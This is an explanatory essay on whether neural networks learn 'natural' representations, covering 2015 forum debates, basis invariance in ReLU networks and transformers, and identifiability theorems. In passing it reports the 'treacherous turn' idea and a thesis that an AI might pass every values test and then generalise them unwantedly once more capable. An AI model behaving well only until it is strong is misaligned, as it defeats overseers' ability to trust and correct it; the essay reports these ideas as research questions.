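# What makes a neural network's learned representation "natural": proposed tests and the difficulty of defining the term

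## The question and the four tests proposed in 2015

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. During training it learns to turn raw input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into other lists of numbers that suit its task better. Researchers call such a list a representation. They sometimes call a representation "natural", meaning roughly that its numbers correspond to things in the world (edges, animals, the brackets in a piece of text) and not just to accidents of one set of training data. The word has no agreed definition, but the idea matters to people who work on AI safety. In *Concept Safety*, Kaj Sotala (2015) took up the common worry that an AI might understand the world in a way quite alien to people. Natural representations would ease that worry.

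### A small image classifier

A hypothetical network sorts small grey photographs into leopards and sofas. Its input is 1,024 numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in a 32-by-32-pixel picture. The network is a series of layers, each made up of units, also called neurons. Each unit multiplies every number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common function replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. With this function, a layer with input x computes h = max(0, Wx + b), where training sets the weights W and the constants b. Engineers call the function a pointwise nonlinearity because it acts on each unit's sum separately.

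Suppose the last layer before a network's output has only two units (real ones have hundreds or thousands). After training, one unit gives large values for spotted surfaces and the other for long straight edges. A photograph of a leopard produces h = (5, 1), and a photograph of a plain sofa produces h = (0, 4). Each pair is the network's representation of that photograph at that layer, though "representation" can also mean the function that produces the pair. Spottedness is a feature, meaning a property of the input that the representation encodes. Here a single unit encodes it, but a feature can also be encoded by a direction that involves many units, or by some larger pattern.

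A readout is anything that takes the pair as its input. Here the readout computes a leopard score, h₁ − h₂, and a sofa score, h₂ − h₁, and picks the label with the higher score. The leopard gets a leopard score of 4 and a sofa score of −4, and the sofa gets the reverse. A further layer would also be a readout, and so is a person who examines the units one by one, trying to work out what each responds to.

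A pair of numbers is a point on graph paper, and the axes of the paper are a basis. The native basis has one axis per unit, with spots along one and straight edges up the other. We can describe the same points with different axes. If a = h₁ + h₂ and b = h₁ − h₂, the leopard's coordinates change from (5, 1) to (6, 4) and the sofa's from (0, 4) to (4, −4). This linear transformation is invertible, since h₁ = (a + b)/2 and h₂ = (a − b)/2, so it loses no information. A readout built for the new axes uses b as the leopard score and −b as the sofa score, and gets exactly the old results. The old readout, if left unchanged, would subtract the second number from the first and give the sofa a leopard score of 8. A person who inspected the new numbers one at a time would find that a increases with both spots and straight edges, a combination that has no common name.

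### Concepts as a side effect

In his April 2015 post, Sotala hypothesised that for a given task and a given kind of data there is a best way to organise the data, and that learning will tend to arrive at it. People and machines might then end up with similar concepts even though brains and computers work very differently. A commenter, jacob_cannell, thought this hardly needed to be a hypothesis, because any fixed set of criteria, constraints and data has a single optimum. He added in brackets that the optimum might have many equivalent encodings. This caveat deserves more emphasis, because the pairs (h₁, h₂) and (a, b) above are two such encodings and only one of them has an axis for spots.

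Sotala answered that the step from "optimal" to "like ours" needs two more assumptions, that the same organisation is best for living cells and for digital computers, and that evolution brought the brain close to it. He doubted that evolution had done so for evolutionarily recent tasks such as abstract mathematics. The commenter jacob_cannell offered some evidence from vision for the first assumption. The first stage of the visual cortex analyses an image with Gabor filters, small striped patches that each respond to edges at one angle, and most layered machine vision systems learn similar filters from natural images. Another commenter, torekp, asked whether anyone knew what criteria the brain's learning had optimised. Without knowing those criteria, we can't use the existence of a unique optimum to predict which concepts a machine will share with people.

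Half a year later, Sotala (2015) approached the question through human values in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*. The essay discusses a familiar thought experiment in which someone tells an AI to maximise human pleasure and it puts everybody on a dopamine drip. Richard Loosemore had objected in 2014 that a machine that misunderstood people so badly would have failed much easier requests long before, such as putting the red block on the green block. Sotala conceded this. He still believed that human values are too complicated for a few simple rules, but he found that belief much less compelling than before, because learning algorithms seemed to pick up complicated concepts without anybody teaching them. His example was an algorithm that only has to judge whether English sentences are valid. He wrote that it builds an internal representation that captures many regularities of the world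 "as a pure side effect of carrying out its task".

Sotala still saw reasons why human values might be hard to instil. One was a thesis about degrees of freedom: a system might learn humanlike values, display them in every test, and then, once it had more than human intelligence, generalise them in a way most people would not want. He also gave the opposite view of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who held that a system taught values consistently and thoroughly while it grows to human level will very probably come to act on them. To support the degrees-of-freedom thesis, Sotala mentioned a person very high on the psychopathy spectrum who, until a rather late age, thought other people's crying was a social strategy. This person relied on that mistaken theory and was still socially successful, even charismatic.

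In the comments under the essay, a reader named Vadim argued that an algorithm that recognises dogs in photographs with one error in a thousand is good as long as the photographs keep coming from the same source. But a system that acts on the world creates situations unlike any it has met, and a low error rate on familiar cases does not guarantee a low one there. Sotala replied that the same argument would imply that people can't apply their values to unfamiliar situations. Few people encounter the dopamine drip while learning their values in childhood, yet most reject it at once, so learning to judge ordinary cases must involve learning enough of their underlying structure to judge strange ones too. Vadim, who like Sotala offered no measurements, thought it almost certain that people have extra information that a learning machine would lack.

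### The doubt and the list

Sotala (2015), in *[link] New essay summarizing some of my latest thoughts on AI safety*, announced the essay on 1 November on LessWrong, a discussion forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. The post drew 27 comments. One commenter had not yet seen a paper that convincingly supported the claim that neural networks learn natural representations of the world. The commenter linked two papers on adversarial examples as evidence against it. Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has slightly altered to make a network misjudge them.

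Someone else asked the commenter to "taboo" natural representations, which on that forum means to explain the term without using it. The commenter said they did not know how to define one, and instead gave four properties that a representation should have before anyone calls it natural. The commenter named only the last property, "canonicality". The other labels were added for convenience.

1. Dataset test: the representation gives good performance on different datasets in the same domain.
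2. Transfer test: it transfers well to new domains.
3. Perturbation test: it is robust to changes of the input image that people cannot see.
4. Canonicality test: if a random invertible linear transformation of the learned features takes the place of the features themselves, performance should get worse.

For the leopard-and-sofa network, the dataset test would mean trying it on leopards and sofas from another collection of photographs. The transfer test would mean using its two-unit layer on a different domain, such as drawings or medical scans. A representation cannot perform a task by itself, so both tests need a readout, but the list does not specify whether to keep the old one or train a new one. New domains usually bring new classes, which makes a new readout hard to avoid in the transfer test. In the dataset test, either readout is possible, and the choice can change the result because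 a representation may keep all the information a task needs in a form that the old readout cannot use.

The commenter repeated the list, with reasons, for a participant called Vika, who had linked a paper on recurrent networks, which process text in sequence. The networks in that paper had learned to track quotation marks and brackets. The commenter knew of many similar papers that found features with pleasing interpretations under some conditions. But as far as the commenter knew, the representations seemed to fail obvious tests of naturalness wherever anyone had analysed them thoroughly.

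The commenter's boldest claim, made under the canonicality test, was that artificial neural networks "almost fundamentally cannot learn natural representations". People interpret a network by picking a hidden unit, looking at which inputs activate it, and concluding that it represents, for example, cats. That conclusion is meaningful only if a unit representing a random mixture of cats, dogs and a hundred other things would not be equally good. But the commenter thought the network would work just as well with such mixtures, in which case its performance does not support the interpretation of the single unit.

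### Replies on data, domains and perturbations

Sotala saw word embeddings as clear progress on the dataset and transfer tests, though he did not mean that existing algorithms would pass every test. A word embedding assigns each word a vector, a list of numbers, so that related words lie close together. Researchers had trained image classifiers to output a point in such a space, so that photographs of dogs land near the vector for "dog" and photographs of cars near "automobile". They then showed the classifiers kinds of object absent from training. Cats landed in the general area of "dog" and close to "cat", and trucks landed fairly near "truck". A Stanford group did this with eight known classes and two unknown ones, and a Google group with a thousand known classes. The new images did not always land exactly on the vector for their class, but they landed close enough to tell two unfamiliar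 classes apart if these were fairly different.

That is a real success of generalisation, but it doesn't fit neatly under either test. The set of classes changed between training and evaluation. A new class is more than a new dataset in the same domain, but it is hardly a new domain. The list doesn't define where one domain ends and the next begins, so a single result can count as a hard case of the dataset test or an easy case of the transfer test.

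Another commenter had the impression that networks can learn natural representations, but noted that each network learns one narrow task. A narrow task encourages shortcuts that people would not find natural, since humans divide the world into objects for a far more general purpose. On this view, networks' representations should become more natural as their tasks come closer to requiring general intelligence. The commenter's examples were question answering and scene description. This prediction can be tested, and it implies that naturalness depends partly on the task.

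One reply noted that the perturbation test is hard to apply to text because it is difficult to make an imperceptible change to a sentence. A pixel's brightness can shift by a thousandth without anyone noticing, but a letter either changes or doesn't, and a reader can see the change. Replacing "imperceptible" with "leaving the meaning alone" would create a different test, one that depends on people's judgement of meaning rather than the limits of their eyesight. For the transfer test, the same reply proposed training a recurrent network on English and running it on LaTeX, the markup language mathematicians use to typeset papers. The writer expected the representations of brackets and quotation marks to carry over. Sotala conceded that many image models at the time failed the perturbation test. He took one of the two linked papers as a sign that researchers were finding the cause and that future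 algorithms would avoid the problem, though he warned that he did not yet fully understand the papers.

### The quarrel over canonicality

The most damaging objection to the list concerned its last item, canonicality. A participant did not see why it should be necessary. They argued that scrambling the numbers just before a nonlinearity will surely destroy performance, because the nonlinearity acts on each number separately and the numbers are now the wrong ones. If the scrambling comes after the nonlinearity, the outputs stop looking meaningful, but the algorithm can still work well. The participant added that even then, robustness to one kind of scrambling does not make the original representation unnatural or every scrambled version equally natural.

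The result of this test also depends largely on whether the readout may adapt. In the leopard-and-sofa network, the change to a and b ruined the results with the old readout but did not affect them with a new one. If the readout must stay fixed, almost any network will get worse and so pass the test, which makes passing weak evidence of naturalness. If a linear readout may adapt, it can compensate completely for the transformation, so the network fails however sensible its units are. The commenter's claim that networks fail almost by their nature makes sense only if the readout may adapt, but the wording of the test does not specify this.

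The proposer made concessions in two steps, first agreeing that the test needed more careful wording and recasting it as an objection to a style of argument. Papers that call a representation natural tend to examine single hidden units instead of the whole space that the layer spans. Such an argument relies on what the proposer called a "delicate symmetry-breaking", in which one set of axes becomes special among all possible sets. Only the training procedure or noise in the data could cause this, since the model itself does not favour any set. An author could answer the objection by explaining why the symmetry broke in a natural way.

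The objector was still unconvinced, because pointwise nonlinearities act only along the unit axes. They therefore give the model a preferred basis and make single units much more meaningful than mixtures of them. The proposer had by then discussed the matter with other people and reached the same conclusion, but still wanted someone to explain why the preferred axes turn out as meaningful as they do, which the proposer called "a much more minor objection". The explanation still matters, because a nonlinearity can favour the unit axes without guaranteeing that spots will lie along one of them. The nonlinearity may also not be the only thing that singles out axes. Another LessWrong discussion, *coordinate free interpretability theory*, presents the data as a candidate, since some pixels of an image are neighbours and others are not, and arbitrarily mixing the pixels would lose that structure.

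### The leopard-print sofa

A commenter in the thread also linked a blog post about Google Photos classifying a leopard-print sofa as a leopard. The invented network would make the same mistake. Given a leopard's spots and a sofa's edges, its representation is (5, 4), so the leopard score is 1 and the sofa score is −1. The commenter took this as support for the "treacherous turn", the idea that an AI might behave well while it is weak and turn on people once it is strong, because the classifier also seemed to perform well and then failed in edge cases. The connection is loose, since nobody supposes that the classifier was hiding anything.

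One reader denied that the network had broken down, arguing that it did what it was trained to do, which was to perform well across a whole training set with little computation per image. The reader thought it fair to compare the network with human vision at its fastest, when a picture appears briefly and the brain has time for only one pass through the visual system, without memory or reasoning. The reader claimed that people do worse under those conditions than current networks, which also use about a thousand times fewer neurons and synapses. The reader also blamed the scoring of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, because it penalises mistaking a dog for a cat no more than confusing two closely related breeds.

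A sceptic asked for a study and pointed out that people find the answer obvious in cases where the network goes wrong. The reader cited a monkey study in which networks from 2013 rivalled the representations in a late stage of the primate visual system, and the sceptic thanked them for it. But that study measured accuracy on a categorisation task, so the reader's claim that hurried humans would also misidentify the leopard-print sofa was still a bet, as the reader had called it. Someone else objected to calling the sofa an edge case, since people don't find it borderline. That seems right. The photograph shows an ordinary piece of furniture, so the example counts against the classifier on the dataset test, without any appeal to new domains or doctored images.

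The proposer thought the degrees of freedom thesis was a good statement of a potential problem, and restated it as a question about whether a very complex statistical problem is identifiable. A quantity is identifiable if the data and the training objective fix it, up to some stated class of transformations. Suppose the training photographs include no leopard-print sofas. Then "more spots than straight edges" and "is an animal" give the same answer on every example, so the data alone provide no reason to prefer either rule, even though the two would disagree about a photograph of such a sofa. A change of axes with a matching readout also produces versions that the data can't distinguish, but these give the same answer on every possible photograph, so they can mislead only someone who interprets single units. The proposer thought it would be very hard to know whether human values leave room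 for the first, more dangerous kind of ambiguity without serious technical analysis or serious experiments.

### Conditions, symptoms or a definition

The proposer offered the four properties as necessary conditions, so a representation that clearly fails one is not natural, but passing all four is not enough to make it natural. One could instead treat the properties as symptoms that tend to accompany naturalness, in which case a failure would lower confidence that a representation is natural without ruling it out. The properties could also be parts of a definition, so that "natural" means passing all four.

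The dispute over canonicality was mainly about this difference. The objector accepted that a network might be unaffected when its outputs are scrambled and still have a natural representation, and so denied that the test states a necessary condition. By the end, the proposer was asking only for an explanation of why the preferred axes are meaningful. The perturbation test has a different problem. It works as a symptom for image networks, but as a condition on every representation, it has no clear meaning for text. If it were part of a definition, the meaning of "natural" would depend on the limits of human eyesight, and an animal with sharper eyes would have to draw the line somewhere else. Naturalness may be relative to an observer in this way, but nobody in the thread proposed that it was.

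## Which changes of coordinates leave a network's behaviour unchanged

The 2015 wording of the canonicality test did not specify whether the later layers (the readout) may adapt to the transformed features. An experimenter can either freeze these layers, so that weights trained on the original features receive the transformed ones, or refit the layers to the transformed features.

### Frozen and refitted readouts

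Suppose a layer's two units give h = (3, 1) for some input, and a linear readout has weights w = (1, −1), so its score is 3 − 1 = 2. The matrix A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] replaces the first number with the sum of both and leaves the second unchanged, so the features become (4, 1). The old weights would now give 4 − 1 = 3. Multiplying them by the inverse of A gives new weights wA⁻¹ = (1, −2), which restore the original score of 4 − 2 = 2. The new weights preserve the score for every input, because (wA⁻¹)(Ah) = wh for any h.

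A frozen readout breaks in this way even if the units were meaningless to begin with. We could call the network with scrambled features (4, 1) and matching weights (1, −2) the original. If we then scrambled its features again and kept those weights, its readout would break too. The test therefore can't distinguish a natural representation from a scrambled copy of it.

The failure is just as uninformative when the linear readout is refitted. If one set of weights can compute a score from h, another set can compute the same score from Ah, so we know before looking at a network that it will fail.

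The refitted test can detect some transformations if the refitting includes regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme weights. A common choice is the sum of the squared weights. If a transformation changes the weights needed for the same scores from (1, −1) to (1, −2), this penalty rises from 2 to 5, and the refitted readout may produce slightly different scores. Performance could fall, or it could rise if the transformation lowers the penalty for using helpful directions. But a rotation leaves the sum of squares unchanged, so adding this penalty doesn't help the test detect rotations.

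A readout that handles one coordinate at a time is more sensitive to the choice of coordinates. A decision tree tests conditions such as whether the first number is above 2, and a person inspecting single units does something similar. For both, units that each mix a hundred features are worse than units that each represent one.

### Linear layers and ReLU layers

In a network made only of linear layers, any invertible linear change of coordinates between layers can be undone by the next layer, leaving the output unchanged. Two layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂ compute W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix A, replacing W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹ gives the same output for every input, though the values between the layers can be completely different. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) makes the same argument about word embeddings. Multiplying the embeddings by a random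 invertible matrix and the next weights by its inverse gives an identical model with different axes. The paper concludes that studying individual coordinates of a word embedding makes no sense. Researchers have to find interesting directions some other way, for example by subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman".

A nonlinearity changes this. The leopard-and-sofa network used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Applied to z = (3, −1), ReLU gives (3, 0). If A is applied first, z becomes (2, −1) and ReLU gives (2, 0), because A adds the second unit's negative value to the first unit before ReLU can remove it. Multiplying by 1.5 in a later layer would restore the original result for z, but not for z′ = (4, −2), which originally gave (4, 0) and now becomes (2, −2) and then (2, 0). The two inputs used to give different results and now give the same one, so no readout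 can separate them.

Doubling a unit's sum before ReLU doubles its output, so the network behaves the same if the corresponding weights in the next layer are halved. Reordering the units is also harmless if the next layer's weights are reordered to match. No other kind of linear change works in general. If a new unit mixed two old ones with positive weights, a negative value in one could cancel a positive value in the other before ReLU. If a new unit used an old one with a negative weight, it would switch on for inputs where the whole original layer gave zeros. So each new unit has to be a single old unit times a positive number. Individual networks may allow further changes that don't follow from the layer's form. For example, the outgoing weights of a unit that never switches on can be anything.

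Reordering units or multiplying their values by positive constants does not change what they represent. A unit that responds to spots still does so if it moves to another position in the layer and its values double. This is a precise version of the 2015 objection that pointwise nonlinearities give a model a preferred basis.

### Rotating a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, in which the changes of coordinates that preserve behaviour differ between parts of the network. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each, which researchers call the residual stream. A series of blocks updates this vector. Each block multiplies the vector by an input matrix, applies a nonlinear operation, and adds its result back to the stream through an output matrix. The pointwise nonlinearities act inside the blocks, after the input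 matrix has changed the coordinates.

Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved in *SliceGPT* that one can rotate the whole stream without changing the model's output. Let Q be a rotation, so that Q times its transpose Qᵀ is the identity. They write each token's vector x as a row, and the rotated network works as follows.

1. The embedding matrix, which supplies the initial vectors, absorbs Q, so the stream starts as xQ instead of x.
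2. Each input matrix absorbs Qᵀ, which cancels the rotation. The nonlinear operation receives exactly the numbers it received before.
3. Each output matrix and its constants absorb Q, so whatever a block adds to the stream is in the rotated coordinates too.
4. The final matrix, which turns the stream into scores for the next token, absorbs Qᵀ and cancels the rotation a last time.

Q has to be a rotation because there is a normalisation step between blocks. In its simplest form, RMSNorm, this step divides the vector by its length. A rotation preserves lengths, so rotating before or after the division gives the same result. The matrix A does not preserve lengths. It takes (3, 1), with length 3.16, to (4, 1), with length 4.12, but leaves (1, 0) unchanged. The division would then be off by a factor that varies from input to input, which no fixed set of weights can correct.

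An older form of the step, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, so rotating the coordinates before LayerNorm generally gives a different result from rotating them after it. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this problem by moving the subtraction and the learned scales into the neighbouring matrices. The rewritten network gives the same output and uses only RMSNorm for normalisation.

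Engineers use this freedom to reduce the memory and computation that models need. Ashkboos and colleagues rotate the stream onto its principal components, the axes along which the data vary most, and delete the axes with the least variation. They removed up to 25% of the parameters of three models. Llama-2 70B and OPT 66B kept 99% of their task performance without further training, and the much smaller Phi-2 kept 90%. *ProcrustesGPT* (2025) searches for the rotation that makes the weights easiest to compress, and *QuaRot* (2024) uses rotations to store and process numbers with four bits each. *GLF-Q* (2026) applies the method to a vision transformer, whose final classification matrix absorbs the inverse rotation.

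This amounts to a refitted canonicality test on large models, with rotations as the transformations, and in exact arithmetic the models fail it completely. Engineers still choose the axes carefully, because deleting an axis or rounding a coordinate acts on the axes one at a time. Two versions of a model with identical outputs can therefore differ greatly in how well they perform after either operation.

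### Angles between output vectors

Some changes to the last step of a language model leave its predictions the same. The model scores each token in its vocabulary by multiplying the final representation h, coordinate by coordinate, with that token's output vector and adding the products. Softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. If h = (3, 1) and the vocabulary has only two tokens, with output vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), their scores are 3 and 1, and softmax gives 88% and 12%. Applying A turns h into (4, 1), and the matching change turns the output vectors into (1, −1) and (0, 1). The scores are still 3 and 1, but the angle between the output vectors has changed from 90 to 135 degrees. Adding the same vector to every output vector also leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it changes every score by the same amount and softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

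The output probabilities used to compute the training loss do not determine the angle between two concept directions, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use that angle to measure how closely the concepts are related. To address this, Park, Choe and Veitch proposed a "causal inner product" in 2023, a different way of measuring angles and lengths. They require concepts that can be varied separately, such as a word's gender and its language, to be at right angles. To derive a formula, they assume that the values of such concepts are statistically independent across the vocabulary. The inner product of two concept directions u and v is then uᵀΣ⁻¹v, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors (a table of how their coordinates vary together).

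The formula removes the ambiguity because when A changes the output vectors, it also changes the covariance Σ, and the two changes cancel. Adding a fixed vector has no effect, because it changes neither the covariance nor the difference between two output vectors. The weak point is the independence assumption, which a real vocabulary need not satisfy. Even a perfect inner product gives only angles and lengths. This helps those who study directions, but it cannot justify interpreting a single unit, because many different sets of perpendicular axes fit the same inner product.

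### What singles out a basis

Elhage and colleagues (2022) call a basis privileged when something about the architecture makes its directions special and so makes features more likely to line up with them. Their examples are the units of image networks and the units inside a transformer's blocks, both of which have a pointwise nonlinearity. They give word embeddings and the residual stream as examples of representations without a privileged basis. They reserve the word "neuron" for the axes of a privileged basis, since it makes sense to ask whether a single coordinate is interpretable only in such a basis. Features may fail to line up with the axes even in a privileged basis, and they cannot all do so if a layer stores more features than it has units (superposition).

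Some forms of regularisation also single out axes. Rotating the basis leaves the sum of squares unchanged but can change the sum of absolute values, which is 1 for the vector (1, 0) and about 1.41 after a 45-degree rotation. Penalising the sum of the activations' absolute values therefore favours representations in which few units are active at a time.

Noise can likewise make some linear transformations harmful, even after refitting. If independent noise of variance 1 enters every unit after the matrix A has acted, the noise in the readout's score has variance 5 with the weights (1, −2), compared with 2 for the original features and weights. A rotation again makes no difference if the noise follows a bell curve. The effect of dropout, a training method that switches off random units, does depend on the axes.

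None of these obviously applies to the residual stream, so its coordinates should be nothing special, yet Tim Dettmers had reported that a few coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. They say that, in theory, an arbitrary invertible linear map of the stream would make no difference. With normalisation this holds only for rotations, but that is enough to make the large values puzzling, because a feature in a random direction should spread its size over all the coordinates.

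Their model had 200 million parameters and a stream with 1,280 coordinates, of which 20 to 60 in a typical layer produced extreme values. To measure the effect without choosing a threshold, they used kurtosis, a number that describes how heavy the tails of a distribution are. If features lie in random directions, the coordinates of one token's vector should look like draws from a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. The model's kurtosis was far higher. After a random rotation of the same vectors, it was almost exactly 3. (A value of 3 doesn't prove that a basis is unprivileged, because features that follow a bell curve themselves would produce it too.)

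They then ruled out two possible causes of the heavy tails. Replacing LayerNorm with a version that treats all rotated bases alike did not remove them. The second possible cause was the limited precision of computer arithmetic, which loses accuracy when large and small numbers share a coordinate. To test it, they trained one model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the computation in the blocks, and another with a different rotation at every point where a block reads or writes. Both performed essentially as well as the ordinary model, which would be surprising if precision made the standard axes valuable. In the model with one shared rotation, the heavy tails disappeared from the stream but reappeared in the coordinates that the blocks used. With independent rotations, only small tails remained.

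The remaining explanation was Adam, the optimiser that adjusts the weights during training. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, the list of numbers that measure how the error responds to each weight. Adam also divides each weight's step by a running estimate of that weight's typical gradient size. If the first gradient is (3, 1), Adam's first step has the proportions (1, 1). If the coordinates are rotated by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (1.41, 2.83), but Adam still moves by (1, 1) in the new coordinates. That step is (1.41, 0) in the original coordinates, which is a different direction. SGD would move along (3, 1) in the original coordinates either way. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah identified Adam as the cause only provisionally, because they had reached that conclusion by ruling out other explanations.

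Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, trained the same 12-million-parameter transformer on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD with momentum, which treats all rotated bases alike. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. Excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, rose above 100 with Adam and stayed around 0 with SGD. This is strong evidence that Adam causes the preferred axes, though it comes from one small model and one dataset. A commenter on the post guessed that switching from Adam to SGD halfway through training would not remove these axes, since SGD has no mechanism that opposes them, but nobody in the discussion reported trying it.

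These results settle part of the 2015 dispute over "delicate symmetry-breaking". In a layer with a pointwise nonlinearity, the model itself breaks the symmetry. The proposer's original view that only training or noise could break it was nearly right for the residual stream, where the architecture allows any rotation and training with Adam singles out the coordinate axes.

The proposer also wanted a reason to think that the symmetry had broken in a natural way, and the transformer results are discouraging on this point. The models with random rotations trained just as well, so the preferred axes look like a side effect of Adam tracking gradient statistics separately for each coordinate. High kurtosis shows that certain coordinates are unusual, but it gives no reason to expect one of them to represent a concept such as "cat". Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that learned features do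 line up with the unusual coordinates, but they give no details. Experiments that rotate the features and measure what people can interpret provide more direct evidence.

### When any invertible map is allowed

The changes of coordinates so far have been linear, but a network could also encode a feature in a curved or otherwise complicated pattern that a linear map would miss. Searching with nonlinear maps could find such features, but it creates a new problem.

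Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied causal abstraction, a way of testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. For each layer, the researcher chooses an invertible "alignment map" that turns the units' values into new coordinates. They assign some of these coordinates to each intermediate variable of the algorithm. They then run the network on two inputs, copy the coordinates for one variable from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

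They prove that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, a perfect match exists between any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions:

1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for finite strings of text.
2. Different inputs always produce different representations, at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some representation that would produce it.
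4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order of layers, to assign one to each variable of the algorithm and still leave one spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The proof relies on the second assumption, under which each representation uniquely identifies its input. An arbitrary map can therefore in effect look up the input, store the value the algorithm needs in one coordinate and keep everything else in the spare ones. By the third assumption, some representation always leads to the required output, and the map can be chosen so that a transplant produces that representation. The match therefore exists whether or not the network computes anything like the algorithm's variables. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

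The assumptions are fairly mild, though there is some doubt about the third because a language model's final layer may be so narrow that some tokens can never be the most probable. In practice this seems rare. The second assumption has been shown to hold with probability one for transformers with random initial weights and unlimited numerical precision.

An existence proof doesn't guarantee that anyone could find such maps, so the researchers also trained some. In one experiment, a small network judged whether the vectors matched in both of two pairs or in neither. When the maps were linear and restricted to rotations, accuracy for the expected algorithms dropped sharply at the third layer, which would suggest that the algorithms' variables were harder to find there. The drop disappeared with nonlinear maps, which also reached over 80% accuracy on untrained networks with random weights. However,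 every kind of map stayed at about 50% for an algorithm that simply copies the first vector. Further experiments suggested that the nonlinear map failed there because it lacked capacity.

In the experiment with language models, the task was to complete a sentence in which one of two named people gives something to the other. The proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. Nonlinear maps matched this algorithm perfectly to models with random weights, at every size from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a sufficiently complex map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly from the start. So a near-perfect match can't be evidence that the model uses the algorithm.

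Sutter and colleagues call this choice a dilemma. Allowing only linear maps assumes in advance how networks encode features, but without that restriction there is no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. The canonicality test has a similar problem. The more transformations it allows, the fewer properties all versions of a representation share. If it allows every transformation, even a match to a sensible algorithm is worthless as evidence.

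The learned nonlinear map worked on new sentences containing familiar names, but failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. Requiring a map to work on new material would therefore exclude at least some of these spurious matches. Linear maps also followed the model's actual progress on the task much more closely. The authors are inclined to count this in favour of linear encoding, but say they can't formalise this intuition. Even the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so a trained rotation may also supply part of the solution itself.

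## Theorems on what data and training can fix

The proposer of the 2015 tests asked whether a very complex statistical problem is identifiable. Statisticians call a model identifiable if two different settings of its parameters θ never assign the same probabilities p_θ to the possible outputs, so that p_θ = p_θ′ implies θ = θ′. Neural networks almost never meet this standard, since reordering their units changes the parameters but not the function. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) therefore use a weaker definition in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*. A representation is identifiable up to a class of transformations if, whenever two models assign the same probabilities, some transformation in the class turns one model's representation into the other's.

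This makes precise the question of whether only one representation fits the data. The data and the training objective determine the properties that every transformation in the class preserves. Any property that some of the transformations change must come from elsewhere, such as the architecture, the optimiser or the random initial weights. If the class contains only reorderings and rescalings of units, and one perfectly trained network has a unit for spots, then every perfectly trained network has one. If the class contains every invertible linear map, one network may have a unit for spots while another has only units that mix features.

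Some theorems compare two learned representations, and others compare a learned representation with the hidden variables that produced the data. The second kind is more ambitious, because networks could all learn the same representation without it matching those variables. Most theorems of both kinds assume unlimited data and training that reaches the best possible value of its objective.

### A rotation that no picture reveals

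Suppose a program draws pictures of a disc. For each picture it chooses a size z₁ and a brightness z₂ independently, both from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Researchers would like an algorithm to recover size in one coordinate and brightness in another from the unlabeled pictures, a task they call unsupervised disentanglement.

Rotating the two variables by 45 degrees gives u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2. The probability of a pair depends only on z₁² + z₂², which a rotation preserves, so u₁ and u₂ are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A second program could choose u₁ and u₂, rotate them back, and then draw the disc as the first program does, producing every picture exactly as often. But both of the second program's variables change when only the size does. If the size rises from 1 to 2 while the brightness stays at 1, they go from (1.41, 0) to (2.12, −0.71).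 An algorithm given only the pictures can't determine which program drew them, so any representation it returns must mix up the variables of at least one program.

Independent variables that follow bell curves of equal width have a joint distribution that looks the same from every angle, so the data can't reveal whether the axes have been rotated. Two independent variables spread evenly between 0 and 1 fill a square, and rotating the square moves its corners. If each picture were a linear function of the variables, we could use the corners to find the axes. Linear independent component analysis (ICA), which recovers independent signals from their mixtures, relies on such departures from the bell curve. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that the nonlinear problem has no unique solution in general.

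Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a matching theorem for disentanglement. It covers any two or more independent variables that have a probability density. The proof bends the variables into bell curves, rotates them and bends them back:

1. Replace each variable with its cumulative probability, the share of cases that fall below it. The results spread evenly between 0 and 1.
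2. Convert each of these numbers to the point on a bell curve with the same cumulative probability.
3. Apply a rotation (or reflection) whose matrix has no zero entries, so that each new coordinate depends on every old one.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1.

For two evenly spread variables, the point (0.84, 0.50) maps to (1, 0) on the bell curves. The 45-degree rotation turns it into (0.71, −0.71), and the last step gives (0.76, 0.24). The new variables have the same distribution as the old ones, but each new variable depends on all the old ones. Infinitely many matrices would work in step 3, so there are infinitely many such alternatives to the true variables. The theorem requires independent variables, but *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) mentions that a similar result probably holds for dependent ones.

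*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the impossibility remains even with infinite data. An inductive bias could help, meaning anything that makes a learner prefer some solutions over others that fit equally well. Locatello and colleagues stress that the bias has to suit the data. A learner may reliably prefer one set of variables, but this is useful only if those variables generated the data. The theorem is about arbitrary data, so it does not rule out that real images have a structure that common methods exploit.

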